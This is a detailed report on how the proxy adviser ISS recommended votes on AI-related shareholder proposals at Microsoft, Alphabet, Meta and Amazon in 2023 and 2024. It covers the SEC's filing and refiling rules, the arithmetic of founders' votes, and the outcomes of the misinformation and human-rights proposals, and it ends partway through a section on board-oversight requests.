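# ISS recommendations on AI shareholder proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

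## How shareholder proposals are voted on and how ISS decides what to recommend

Proxy advisers research the items on companies' ballots and recommend to investors how to vote. The largest is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), and its main rival is Glass Lewis. Both advise on shareholder proposals, which are requests that a shareholder places on the ballot of a company's annual meeting. Since 2023, investors in Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have used such proposals to ask for reports on false content made with generative AI, AI's effects on human rights and the data used to train models. Some have also asked for formal board oversight of AI. ISS supported many of these proposals and opposed others. All of them are advisory, so a board need not act even if a majority votes in favour.

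*Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, an FTI Consulting review by Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, found that all 20 AI proposals that went to a vote at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024 failed. The highest support was 43.3%, at Netflix. The percentages still matter because investors read them as a measure of concern, and a company can keep a proposal off later ballots if it received too little support.

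### From filing to count

Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder proposal, such as a request for a report on the risks of its AI products, in its own voting materials. The investor then doesn't have to pay to write to every other shareholder. To qualify, the investor must first have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach a threshold. These are tiny stakes in companies of this size, and the filers that Cavé and colleagues list include union funds and a Baptist mission society as well as large pension funds.

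The proposal and its supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words, as the law firm guide Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements* explains. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting. (In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule, as ICCR (2026), an investor coalition, reported, and McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still supplying arguments against the plan for visits to Congress on 1 December.)

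Before a vote, a company that receives a proposal can argue to the SEC that Rule 14a-8 lets it leave the proposal out, or it can negotiate with the shareholder who filed it. Apple and Disney tried the first option in 2024, after the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, asked them to report on their use of AI. Both said that the matter was ordinary business, which the rule leaves to management, but the SEC disagreed. Disney then promised better disclosure and the AFL-CIO withdrew its request, as it did at Comcast.

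If neither happens, the proposal goes on the ballot, usually with a statement from the board urging shareholders to vote against it. Lee and Souther (2026) found in *Beyond Bias*, a study of shareholder proposals at US companies, that boards explicitly opposed 98.1% of the proposals they did not endorse. Cavé and colleagues found that boards have tended to respond to AI proposals by saying that existing policies already cover the concern or that a report would reveal strategic information.

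The proxy advisers then send clients reports with a recommendation on each item. Most large investors vote by proxy before the meeting, and the company publishes the count soon after it. The main figure is total support, the percentage of all votes cast that favoured the proposal. Glass Lewis expects a board to engage with shareholders once total support passes 30%, according to a summary by the law firm WSGR.

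If the investor submits the proposal again, the company may be able to leave it out. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8*, a final rule adopted in 2020, lets a company exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past five years, most recently within the past three, and support in the latest vote was too low. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. The old minimums were 3%, 6% and 10%, so a proposal that keeps drawing 12% could once return every year but can now be excluded after its second vote.

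### What ISS sells

ISS was founded in 1985. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange group, owns most of it, and the private equity firm Genstar Capital and ISS's managers also hold stakes. ISS's *Americas Proxy Voting Guidelines Benchmark Policy Changes for 2026* (2025) lists about 2,600 employees and 3,400 clients. Most demand for voting advice comes from institutions such as fund managers and pension funds, which may hold shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot themselves.

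Some of the largest asset managers are leaving proxy advisers. Teneo's *A Proxy Odyssey* (2026) reports that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo now use their own AI voting systems, and predicts that most large US managers will do the same while smaller ones keep buying advice.

ISS also sells governance consulting to companies, and critics suspect that this biases its voting advice in those companies' favour. ISS says a firewall separates the two businesses. Lee and Souther could not test the suspicion directly because ISS does not disclose which companies buy its consulting. They did find that when a company reported hiring some outside governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that its own published guidelines seemed to favour. This is consistent with the critics' suspicion, but it could also be because companies that hire consultants lobby harder in general.

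The advice ISS gives a client can depend on which voting policy the client uses. When people say that "ISS recommended" something, they usually mean its recommendation under the standard policy, called the Benchmark. ISS revises the Benchmark every year and says that it draws on regulation, market trends and academic research to do so (ISS, 2025). Investors with particular aims can instead choose a special policy or have a custom one applied.

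These policies differ greatly on AI. ISS's *Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* (2025) added a section on AI that applies to meetings from February 2026. ISS will generally support proposals for AI reports or policies in line with internationally accepted frameworks. The risks listed in the section include misinformation, the acquisition of data, and customers' use of AI for surveillance in conflict zones. ISS says it already followed this approach for clients who use these guidelines. ISS's *Climate US Policy Updates* for 2026 also contain a section on AI. The Benchmark changes for 2026 do not, and WSGR found no AI section in the 2025 changes. ISS can therefore recommend that one client vote against an AI proposal and another vote for it.

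### The case-by-case test

Under the Benchmark, ISS judges social and environmental proposals one at a time. The main criterion is whether carrying out the request is "likely to enhance or protect shareholder value". ISS lists the factors that bear on this:

- whether law or regulation already deals with the issue;
- whether the company has already responded sufficiently;
- how its practices compare with the standard in its industry;
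- whether it faces significant controversies, fines or lawsuits over the issue;
- whether the request is unduly burdensome, in scope or timing, or overly prescriptive;
- for requests for a report, whether enough information is already public, and whether the report would expose confidential information and hurt the company competitively.

For 2026 ISS added a further factor, whether the proposal concerns substantive matters that may affect shareholders' interests, including their rights.

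ISS does not say how much weight each factor on its list carries. If a company publishes a great deal about AI but also faces lawsuits over it, the guidelines do not establish which fact should prevail. Some kinds of request do have an advantage. An adviser can more easily call a request for a new board committee prescriptive, because it specifies how the directors should organise themselves, while a request for a report leaves the board free to run the business as it likes.

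Lee and Souther measured how much discretion ISS's guidelines leave it. They gave Llama, a language model made by Meta, the text of each proposal, its supporting statement and the board's reply, and had the model recommend a vote for or against. The model's recommendations matched ISS's 71.7% of the time. Adding ISS's guideline for that kind of proposal raised the match only to 75%, so someone who reads the published policy closely will still often guess wrong about a given ballot. The match was lowest where the guideline called for case-by-case judgement. Such guidelines grew from less than 15% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals early in the study's 2009–2021 period to nearly 45% by its end.

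Until recently, ISS generally supported proposals asking for a report on a company's human rights standards and policies, unless the information was already public. For meetings from 1 February 2026, it decides these case by case too, considering what is already public, whether the company lags its peers, and any recent controversies, fines or lawsuits. *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, describes this and similar changes on climate and diversity as the end of a presumption of support, and suggests that investor sentiment and political pressure on proxy advisers both contributed.

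The change affects AI proposals less than it first appears to, because ISS has a separate guideline for proposals that ask a company to assess the human rights risks in its operations, or to report on how it assesses them. Many requests about human rights due diligence (a company's process for finding, preventing and dealing with harm to people's rights linked to its products) fit that guideline better. ISS already decided proposals under that guideline case by case before 2026, and it kept the same factors. By late November 2026, ISS had also published its Benchmark policy changes for 2027, which take effect on 1 February (Duman, 2026, *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*).

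### How far votes follow ISS

Proposals that ISS supports tend to get more votes, but its support may not be the cause, since ISS may favour what investors would have favoured anyway. ISS's account of its 2026 changes gives some evidence that investors' opinions influence its policy. It said that it dropped its general support for human rights reports because of feedback from clients and a continued decline in votes for such proposals.

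One way to isolate the effect of ISS's advice is to compare companies that are nearly identical except for the advice they received. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen did this in a 2016 article that Lee and Souther cite among the evidence for ISS's influence. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined executive pay more closely at companies whose shareholder returns had fallen below their industry's median. Companies just below the median were much like those just above it, but were more likely to receive a negative recommendation. From the difference in votes between the two groups, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support for the pay package by about 25 percentage points.

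The effect is large, and investors' prior opinions cannot easily explain it. But it comes from votes on executive pay, which boards put forward, at a time when the big fund managers relied more on outside advice. We can't assume the effect is the same size for AI proposals.

Lee and Souther's results suggest that voters also respond to a proposal's merits. Among proposals with the same ISS recommendation, those that the language model favoured drew significantly more support. This held even among mutual funds that had voted differently from ISS's recommendations more than 5% of the time in the previous year. Some of the apparent obedience to ISS is probably agreement, since ISS and the funds read the same proposals, but it is unclear how much.

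### The arithmetic of founders' votes

At Alphabet and Meta, outside investors cannot pass a proposal that the founders oppose, even if they all vote for it. This is because both companies have dual-class shares, meaning one class has more votes per share than another. The founders' shares carry ten votes each.

In a hypothetical company with 46 shares, the founder owns six shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 40, with one vote each. The founder therefore has 60 of the 100 votes while owning 13% of the shares.

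Now let everyone vote, and let the founder vote against a proposal that receives 20 votes in favour. Total support is 20%. All 20 of those votes came from outsiders, who had 40 to cast, so half of the outside vote was in favour. This second figure is outside support, the percentage in favour once the votes of founders and other insiders are left out. Campaigners call it the independent shareholder vote. In general, if insiders cast a fraction f of all votes, and cast them all against, then

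outside support = total support / (1 − f)

Outside support cannot exceed 100%, so total support cannot exceed 1 − f, which is 40% in the example. Even if every outside investor voted in favour, the proposal would lose by 60 to 40.

The same division affects the right to refile because the SEC's minimums apply to total support. The minimums work out as follows at the invented company.

| Votes on the subject in the past five years | Total support needed to refile | Outside support this requires |
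|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 15% | 37.5% |
| Three or more | 25% | 62.5% |

After its third vote, a proposal there needs well over half of the outside vote to be sure of a place on the next ballot. The founder's votes also make any effect of ISS's advice look smaller. If a recommendation swayed a quarter of the outside vote, total support would rise by only ten points.

The formula depends on two assumptions that may not hold at real companies. The first is that f is the insiders' share of the votes actually cast. If a quarter of the outside votes at the invented company went unused, the founder would have 60 of the 90 votes cast, and the ceiling would fall from 40% to 33%. The second is that all insiders vote against the proposal. If five of the 20 votes in favour had come from the founder, outside support would be 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, but the formula would still give 50%.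 Companies report vote totals but not how each holder voted, so published figures for outside support are estimates.

ISS opposes unequal voting rights and, under its Benchmark policy, generally recommends votes against directors of companies that have them. It makes exceptions, such as for newly listed companies whose extra votes expire within seven years. The founders' votes also count in these director elections.

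### What outsiders can learn of ISS's advice

ISS publishes its guidelines but sells its reports on individual companies to clients, so its recommendation on a particular proposal becomes public mostly when someone else has a reason to share it. Filers announce the recommendation when it helps their campaign, and companies may dispute it in a letter to shareholders. Journalists obtain some reports, and consultants compile recommendations in tables.

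US mutual funds must publish their votes each year, and these records offer a further clue to ISS's position. The votes of a fund that follows the Benchmark to the letter in effect show that position, but the records don't distinguish them from the votes of funds that use the Sustainability policy or their own judgement. ISS also guards its data on clients' choices, and in September 2026 it went to court against an SEC subpoena for data on how they had voted (ISS, 2026).

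Cavé and colleagues had Glass Lewis's position on all 20 AI proposals that came to a vote between January 2023 and June 2024, but ISS's position on only seven. Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20, and ISS supported six of the seven. Those seven are not a fair sample, because they are only the recommendations that became public, and filers have more reason to publicise support than opposition. ISS's other 13 recommendations can't be inferred from the vote results, since a proposal can do well without ISS's support or badly with it. Academic data don't supply them either, because the ISS recommendations that Lee and Souther used end in 2021, two years before the first votes in FTI's review.

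## 2023: ISS supports human-rights reports but opposes the AI misinformation proposal at Microsoft

The first six votes in FTI's review took place in May and June 2023. Shareholders of Amazon, Meta and Alphabet voted on proposals about facial recognition, surveillance by customers, ad-targeting systems and the work of an audit committee. ISS's later review, *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025), counts surveillance and targeted advertising as AI-related subjects. ISS recommended voting for five of the six proposals, and Cavé and colleagues report no ISS position on the sixth.

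### Surveillance at Amazon

Amazon's shareholders voted on two of the proposals on 24 May. The American Baptist Home Mission Society asked for an independent study of whether customers could use Amazon's products for mass surveillance that violated human rights. Harrington Investments asked for a third-party report on the human rights risks of Rekognition, the facial recognition software that Amazon sells to governments. Harrington argued that there was little evidence that the directors had rigorously assessed what Rekognition could cost the company. It also wrote that nearly 70 organisations had asked Amazon to stop selling the software (proposal reproduced in ICCR, 2023).

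Amazon (2023) replied that it already limited misuse through contract terms and customer training. It also cited an evaluation by the firm Credo AI, which found that Rekognition performed well across demographic groups. That finding is relevant to concerns about discrimination but doesn't resolve those about surveillance, since a government can misuse an accurate system as easily as an inaccurate one. Amazon had also suspended sales to police departments indefinitely, but a supporter of the proposal pointed out, in a comment that ICCR published, that the company could still sell to other government bodies, including repressive ones abroad.

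ISS's reasons for supporting the two proposals are not public. Some investors published theirs through PRI, a responsible-investment network. PRI's *Rekognition* page quotes EFG Asset Management as wanting more disclosure on how Amazon manages human rights risks, and EFG gave the same reason for supporting the customer study. Anima, another fund manager, acknowledged Amazon's guidelines on facial recognition but noted that the controversies continued, according to PRI's *Customer due diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Neither investor attributed its reasoning to ISS. AllianceBernstein (2023) voted against the customer study because it judged that Amazon's recent actions had largely dealt with the request. These investors disagreed about whether the company had already done enough, and ISS based its advice on Microsoft later that year on the same question.

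The customer study won 34.2% and the Rekognition report 37.5%. These are high figures for proposals that a board opposes, though the second was a small step back. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) records 40.69% for the 2022 version, after four years in which Harrington said support had kept rising. (A year later, support for both proposals was only about half as high.)

### Advertising and algorithms at Meta and Alphabet

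At Meta's meeting on 31 May, Mercy Investment Services asked for an independent assessment of how targeted advertising affected human rights. According to the proposal text published by NEI Investments (2022), nearly 97% of Facebook's revenue in 2021 came from advertising. The Canadian shareholder group SHARE filed a similar request at Alphabet on behalf of the United Church of Canada Pension Plan, and said advertising made up about 80% of Alphabet's revenue. Both assessments would therefore have examined the company's main business, whereas Rekognition is one of Amazon's many products.

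Trillium Asset Management asked Alphabet for technical information, including figures, on how its algorithms target advertisements, how often they make errors and how they affect what users say and see. Jonas Kron of Trillium, quoted by Nordot, said that the public lacked trust in such "black box systems". ISS supported this proposal and both requests on targeted advertising, but again its reasons are not public.

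Harrington also had a proposal on Alphabet's ballot, requesting an independent assessment of whether the board's Audit and Compliance Committee was effectively overseeing major risks to stakeholders, including those from AI. Glass Lewis supported it, but it won only 8.4% of the vote. ISS's recommendation is not known.

The founders' votes make the totals at Meta and Alphabet hard to compare with Amazon's. The table gives the totals and the insiders' voting power from Cavé and colleagues. The last column shows the outside support estimated from each total.

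| Company and request | Total support | Insiders' voting power | Approximate outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: customers' use of surveillance technology | 34.2% | 12.3% | 39% |
| Amazon: facial recognition | 37.5% | 12.3% | 43% |
| Meta: targeted advertising | 17.0% | 61.2% | 44% |
| Alphabet: targeted advertising | 18.0% | 52.9% | 38% |
| Alphabet: algorithm disclosure | 17.0% | 52.9% | 36% |
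| Alphabet: audit committee review | 8.4% | 52.9% | 18% |

After this conversion, the five proposals that ISS supported all fall between 36% and 44%. Meta's proposal tied for the lowest total of the five but had the highest outside support.

These estimates are probably too low, because some outside shareholders did not vote. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2023, votes for and against the AI proposal came to 68% of the company's shares. If Meta's outside shareholders had voted at that rate, total support of 17.0% would mean about 56% support among them. The exact size of the founders' stakes affects the estimates less. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Big Tech executives continue to dismiss shareholders' human rights concerns* gives Alphabet's founders 51.3% of the votes, and using that figure lowers the estimate for targeted advertising by only about one point.

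PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* page shows that the Meta proposal won 23.76% in 2022. Support fell to 17.0% in 2023. If the insiders' share of the vote was about the same in both years, the same arithmetic puts the fall in outside support at some 17 points.

### Arjuna Capital's Proposal 13

A shareholder proposal on generative AI reached the ballot at Microsoft. The company had launched a version of its Bing search engine in February 2023 that used technology from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and users soon found that it made up facts. A group of investors announced the proposal on 12 July in Open MIC's *Microsoft Investors Demand Answers on Misinformation and Disinformation Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The investment firm Arjuna Capital led the filing on behalf of Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and co-founder of the band Nirvana. Azzad Asset Management,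 the campaign groups Open MIC and Ekō, and two foundations joined the filing.

This was the first AI misinformation proposal, the request that Arjuna later took to Meta and Alphabet. It appeared as Proposal 13 in Microsoft's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023). Arjuna asked the board to publish a report within a year of the meeting, and to update it annually, covering:

- the risks to Microsoft's operations and finances from its role in false content made or spread with AI;
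- the risks to public welfare;
- any steps the company planned to take to remedy the harm;
- "the effectiveness of such efforts".

The board could leave out proprietary or legally privileged information. Arjuna did not specify any measurements, so the directors could have decided how to judge effectiveness.

In its supporting statement, Arjuna quoted Microsoft's own warning that Bing's answers might "sound convincing" but be wrong, and pointed to the elections due in 2024. Its main financial argument was that Microsoft might be legally liable for what Bing writes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but many legal experts thought it might not cover answers that Bing writes itself. Arjuna also objected that Microsoft had eliminated its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. It cited regulators' investigations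 of ChatGPT but no fine or lawsuit against Microsoft over AI falsehoods, which was a weakness under ISS's Benchmark policy because that policy takes fines and lawsuits into account.

The board replied that another report was unnecessary. It cited several existing publications, including a May 2023 white paper on Bing and a September 2023 filing under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, which covered generative AI. It also described measures such as attaching cryptographic labels to AI-generated images to record where they came from. The board said that closing what remained of the ethics team had affected seven people, and that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. It added that Microsoft had promised the US government in July 2023 to publish an annual report on how it governs AI, with the first due before June 2024.

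Novoselic presented the proposal in a recorded video at the meeting on 7 December. According to Microsoft's transcript (2023), he said that the new Bing gave inaccurate answers 10% of the time and asked what would happen if someone used the company's technology to manipulate an election. He dismissed Microsoft's existing reports as "principles and platitudes" that lacked concrete actions. Keith Dolliver, Microsoft's corporate secretary, answered that the company already published in-depth reports and had more coming. In the questions that followed, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that each AI application came with "an entire AI safety architecture", according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*. The speeches could not have changed many votes, because shareholders had cast the vast majority of them before the meeting.

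Microsoft's *Current Report* (2023) lists 1.08 billion votes for the proposal and 4.00 billion against, or 21.2% in favour. Insiders held less than 1% of the votes, so outside support was also about 21%. The proposal came third among the nine shareholder proposals on the ballot, behind a request for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, which received 33.6%, and, very narrowly, one on tax transparency. The result was well above the 5% that Arjuna needed to refile, but below Glass Lewis's 30% threshold for engagement.

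### Why both advisers opposed it

ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended voting against Proposal 13, the only proposal in FTI's review that ISS is known to have opposed. Cavé and colleagues report that ISS considered Microsoft's disclosure sufficient. Glass Lewis judged that the company had already disclosed a great deal about its thinking on AI and its measures to reduce the risks. This reasoning fits the Benchmark's case-by-case test.

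The filers answered that Microsoft had described its policies without showing whether they worked. Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence's Mis- and Disinformation Problem*, released on the day of the vote, called the commitments in the company's reports generic. Before the meeting, Open MIC's *Shareholders Demand Transparency from Microsoft on Material Risks of AI-Powered Disinformation* (2023) had acknowledged that Microsoft had adopted AI principles, reported under the European and Australian codes and built new tools for elections. Open MIC's director, Michael Connor, said that this was not enough and that Microsoft "needs to show its work".

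The board's reply supports the filers on this point. It covered the risks to the public and the company's countermeasures in some detail, but cited no assessment of the risks to Microsoft's own finances. On effectiveness, the board said only that it believed the programme was "longstanding and effective", and gave no information on how often Microsoft's products still produced falsehoods. ISS's guidelines don't specify which kind of information a company must publish for its disclosure to be sufficient, so ISS could oppose the proposal without departing from them.

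This advice is harder to reconcile with ISS's support for the proposals at Amazon, which had also pointed to existing policies and even to an outside evaluation. The long controversy over Rekognition may explain the difference, as may the Amazon filers' request for an independent examination of the risks, but ISS has not published an explanation. ISS does not seem to have objected to the misinformation request itself, since it recommended votes for the same proposal at Meta and Alphabet in May 2024, according to the timeline in Open MIC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation* (2024).

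### Microsoft's first transparency report

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after the vote. Open MIC (2024) wrote that the report followed the 21% result and reflected several of the issues in Proposal 13, but conceded that Microsoft did not present it as a response.

The vote is unlikely to have produced the report, because Microsoft had made its promise to the US government five months earlier, and the board had cited that promise in opposing the proposal. The investors announced their filing in the same month as the promise, but nothing links the two. The vote may still have influenced the report's contents, though there is no direct evidence of that either.

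The report also helps test the advisers' judgement, because it was the main new disclosure the board had told shareholders to expect. It is unclear whether ISS gave that promise any weight. Open MIC found that the report explained Microsoft's internal processes better than anything the company had published before, but contained few numbers that outsiders could use to track harm from year to year. Microsoft described how it looks for "jailbreaks", in which users get around a model's safeguards, but not how often they succeed. It said employees had flagged more than 300 potentially damaging uses of its products in 2023, but not what those uses were or how many of the warnings its leaders had upheld. It also reported 30 responsible AI tools without explaining what they do.

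Open MIC co-filed the proposal and had an interest in finding the report inadequate, but these omissions are specific and easy to check. It also praised the report's passage on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard had obtained harmful content from Microsoft's image generator, Designer, in 12% of its test scenarios, and the figure fell to 3.6% after Microsoft adjusted the safety settings. The filers had wanted this kind of evidence, which measures both a risk and the effect of a remedy, and Microsoft had been able to publish it. But it covers only one product, and a rate in test scenarios doesn't show how much harmful content real users produce.

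Open MIC concluded that the report requested in Proposal 13 was "nowhere to be found". In July 2024 it refiled the proposal at Microsoft with Arjuna and Ekō.

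## Spring 2024: founders' votes defeat the misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet, and board-oversight proposals fail

Arjuna Capital, Open MIC and Ekō brought the AI misinformation proposal to Meta and Alphabet in spring 2024, and this time ISS supported it. Open MIC dates the recommendation on Meta to 13 May and the one on Alphabet to 23 May, each about two weeks before the meeting. The proposal received 16.7% of the vote at Meta on 29 May and 17.6% at Alphabet on 7 June. Total support was lower than at Microsoft, but support among outside shareholders was more than twice as high as it was there.

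The request had barely changed from the one at Microsoft, except that the filers now asked how each company would measure the effectiveness of its remedies instead of asking about the effectiveness itself. They also added complaints specific to each company. In the statement reproduced in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, they wrote that in November 2023 Meta had split up its team for preventing harm from AI. In the Alphabet proposal, they cited a study in which a Google chat system made things up 27% of the time, the worst rate of any system tested, according to PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*.

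### ISS's reasons and the boards' replies

Both boards responded much as Microsoft's had. Meta's board called the report "unnecessary" given the company's existing efforts, which included five "pillars" of responsible AI and spending on safety and security (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). Alphabet's board said that the company's risk frameworks, policies and tools provided a foundation for dealing with AI-generated falsehoods, and that the company tested its models before launch and reported publicly on the work.

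ISS did not accept this kind of answer at Meta, though it had at Microsoft. Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024) quotes ISS's view that more disclosure on how Meta manages these risks "would be beneficial for shareholders". ISS also cited an EU investigation into whether Meta had done enough to protect coming elections and combat foreign disinformation. It noted that the European Commission, like the filers, wanted more information on how Meta reduced the risks of generative AI.

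The investigation is the clearest documented difference between the Meta and Microsoft cases. At Microsoft, the filers could not point to a fine or lawsuit over AI falsehoods. A regulator's request for the same information also makes it harder for a company to argue that it has already published enough. ISS also mentioned Meta's unequal voting rights, but it is unclear whether ISS treated them as a reason for its advice or as background.

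ISS's reasons at Alphabet are not public. The company's AI products had already failed visibly by then. Its Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images earlier in the year, and in late May its new AI search feature showed users advice to put glue on pizza. The filers' main complaint was the same as at Microsoft. In a letter to Alphabet's shareholders, Open MIC argued that nobody outside the company could judge how much risk it was taking on without regular figures on how well its safeguards worked.

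### Counting the outside vote at Meta

Open MIC published two different figures for outside shareholders' support at Meta. *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, released the week after the meeting, gives 53.6%, while *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) gives 56.3%. The official count in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) is detailed enough to determine the correct figure.

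Meta does not publish results by class of share, but it does state how much of each class was present at the meeting. (A shareholder proposal for it to publish results by class failed on the same ballot, with 17.1% of the vote.) It lists 3,448,102,660 shares for Class B, the founder's class. That figure must be votes, because Class B shares carry ten votes each, so that many shares would have produced over 34 billion votes, and the whole count came to about 5 billion. If all the Class B votes went against the proposal, subtracting them from the total against leaves the outside votes against.

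| Votes on the misinformation proposal at Meta | Millions |
|---|---|
| For | 838.8 |
| Against | 4,175.4 |
| Total for and against | 5,014.2 |
| Class B votes, assumed to be all against | 3,448.1 |
| Outside votes against (4,175.4 − 3,448.1) | 727.3 |
| Outside votes for and against (838.8 + 727.3) | 1,566.1 |

A majority of the outside votes cast, 53.6% (838.8 / 1,566.1), therefore favoured the report. The first release was right, and the 56.3% figure is probably the same number with two digits swapped.

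The quicker method used above for the 2023 votes gives a much lower answer. Cavé and colleagues list Meta's directors and executives as holding 61.1% of the voting power, and dividing total support by the remaining 38.9% gives only 43%. That is too low because many outside votes never entered the count:

- about 416 million votes were absent from the meeting altogether;
- another 205 million belonged to people who hold shares through a broker and had sent no instructions, which leaves the broker free to vote on routine items such as the choice of auditor but not on shareholder proposals;
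- 10 million were abstentions.

Together these make up roughly 29% of the outside votes. Excluding them raises the insiders' share of the votes counted from 61.1% to 68.8%. Dividing 16.7% by the remaining 31.2% again gives 53.6%.

### Who is an insider at Alphabet?

Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) lists 2.22 billion votes for the misinformation proposal and 10.40 billion against. Directors and executives held 53.3% of the voting power. If they cast that share of the votes, all against, outside support was about 38%. Open MIC puts outside support at 45.7%.

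Alphabet did not state how many votes of each class were present, but Open MIC's figure provides a way to estimate turnout. To arrive at 45.7%, Open MIC must have removed about 7.75 billion votes from the count. If those were the insiders' 53.3%, Alphabet had a total of around 14.5 billion votes, and about 91% of them were present at the meeting. That turnout is plausible, since *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of a later vote, puts that year's at 91.3%.

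Open MIC's figure therefore seems sound, but it depends on who counts as an insider. At Meta, the insiders' votes are nearly the same as the Class B votes, but at Alphabet some ten-vote shares belong to people who are neither directors nor executives. By April 2026, Alphabet's Class B shares carried 58.9% of all votes, and directors and executives held about 92% of that class. If Class B had a similar share of the votes in 2024, and all its holders voted against the proposal, support among holders of ordinary one-vote shares was about 55%. It is uncertain whether most of Alphabet's ordinary shareholders wanted the report, because that depends on how a few holders of ten-vote shares voted, which is not public.

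### The comparison with Microsoft

The three votes on the misinformation proposal look like a test of ISS's influence.

| Meeting | ISS | Glass Lewis | Total support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Against | Against | 21.2% | about 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | For | For | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | For | For | 17.6% | 45.7% |

Compared with Microsoft, outside support was about 32 points higher at Meta and about 25 points higher at Alphabet. Neither gap can be attributed to ISS's advice on AI alone, because Glass Lewis changed sides at the same time and the two advisers' influence can't be separated using these three votes. The Alphabet gap happens to match the effect that Malenko and Shen found for ISS's advice on executive pay.

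The companies also differed in ways that could have influenced investors regardless of the advisers' recommendations. Microsoft had promised an annual report on how it governs AI. Meta was under investigation and runs social networks where other people's false content spreads, so its exposure was wider. Investors had also had another half-year to see the technology go wrong. Some large investors had not needed the advisers' encouragement. Open MIC reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS all supported the proposal at Microsoft.

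Outside shareholders at Meta chose between proposals, which counts against the idea that they vote for almost anything as a protest against Mark Zuckerberg's control. The same subtraction gives outside support of about 18% for a report on human rights risks in markets outside the US and about 10% for a report on political advertising, both well below the figure for the misinformation report.

### Human rights reports and ISS's reversal at Amazon

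Most filers of the 2023 human rights proposals returned in 2024. SHARE again asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights, and Mercy Investment Services did the same at Meta. According to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Tech Proposals* (2024), Mercy argued that Meta already had to report on its advertising systems under the EU's Digital Services Act and could extend that work to the rest of the world. At Amazon, shareholders voted again on proposals about customers' possible misuse of its technology and about facial recognition.

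ISS had supported all four requests in 2023. Glass Lewis supported them in both years.

| Company and request | 2023 total | 2024 total | ISS in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: targeted advertising | 18.0% | 18.6% | Not public |
| Meta: targeted advertising | 17.0% | 14.5% | Not public |
| Amazon: due diligence on customers | 34.2% | 16.8% | Against |
| Amazon: facial recognition | 37.5% | 19.1% | Not public |

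In 2024, the misinformation proposals received about 48% of the votes cast by outside shareholders at Alphabet and 46% at Meta. At Alphabet, the proposal for an advertising assessment received slightly more support than the one for a misinformation report.

ISS is known to have changed its advice only once, on a proposal about Amazon's customers. ADL (2024), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, announced on 9 May that ISS had recommended voting against the proposal. ADL had been campaigning for that outcome. It objected that the filers singled out Israel among foreign countries and accused its government of using Amazon's cloud services to support "apartheid". It also said the proposal aimed to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel.

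Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) describes the proposal as a request for a report on customer due diligence. Such a report would have left the contract in place. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which led the filing, complained that Amazon had refused a third-party assessment despite two years of substantial support.

ADL did not quote ISS's reasons, so there is no evidence that ISS shared ADL's objections. ISS could have decided that Amazon's disclosure had improved, or that the new wording was too one-sided to support. Some investors seem to have found the proposal awkward, since holders of 160 million shares abstained on it, compared with 64 million on the facial recognition proposal.

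ISS's reversal may explain why support for the customer due diligence proposal halved, but support for the facial recognition proposal fell slightly more, by 18 points compared with 17. If ISS still supported the facial recognition proposal, something other than its advice must have caused most of that fall, and could have caused the other one too. If ISS had turned against both proposals, its advice could explain a good part of each fall. ISS's recommendation on facial recognition would show which is true, but it is not public. Glass Lewis's advice did not change, so it can't explain either fall.

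### Telling a board how to organise itself

In 2024, two filers asked for changes to the board rather than a report. At Amazon, the AFL-CIO wanted a new committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. The committee would have been free to meet employees, customers and suppliers and to hire its own experts, according to Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Human Rights Impact on AI Deployment* (2024). The union federation said, for example, that AI used in personnel decisions could lead to discrimination, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Rebuff Studying AI’s Impact on Human Rights* (2024) reported.

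Trillium Asset Management made a more modest request at Alphabet. It asked the board to amend the charter of the existing Audit and Compliance Committee to make clear that the committee oversees the company's AI activities and ensures that management fully carries out Alphabet's published AI Principles.

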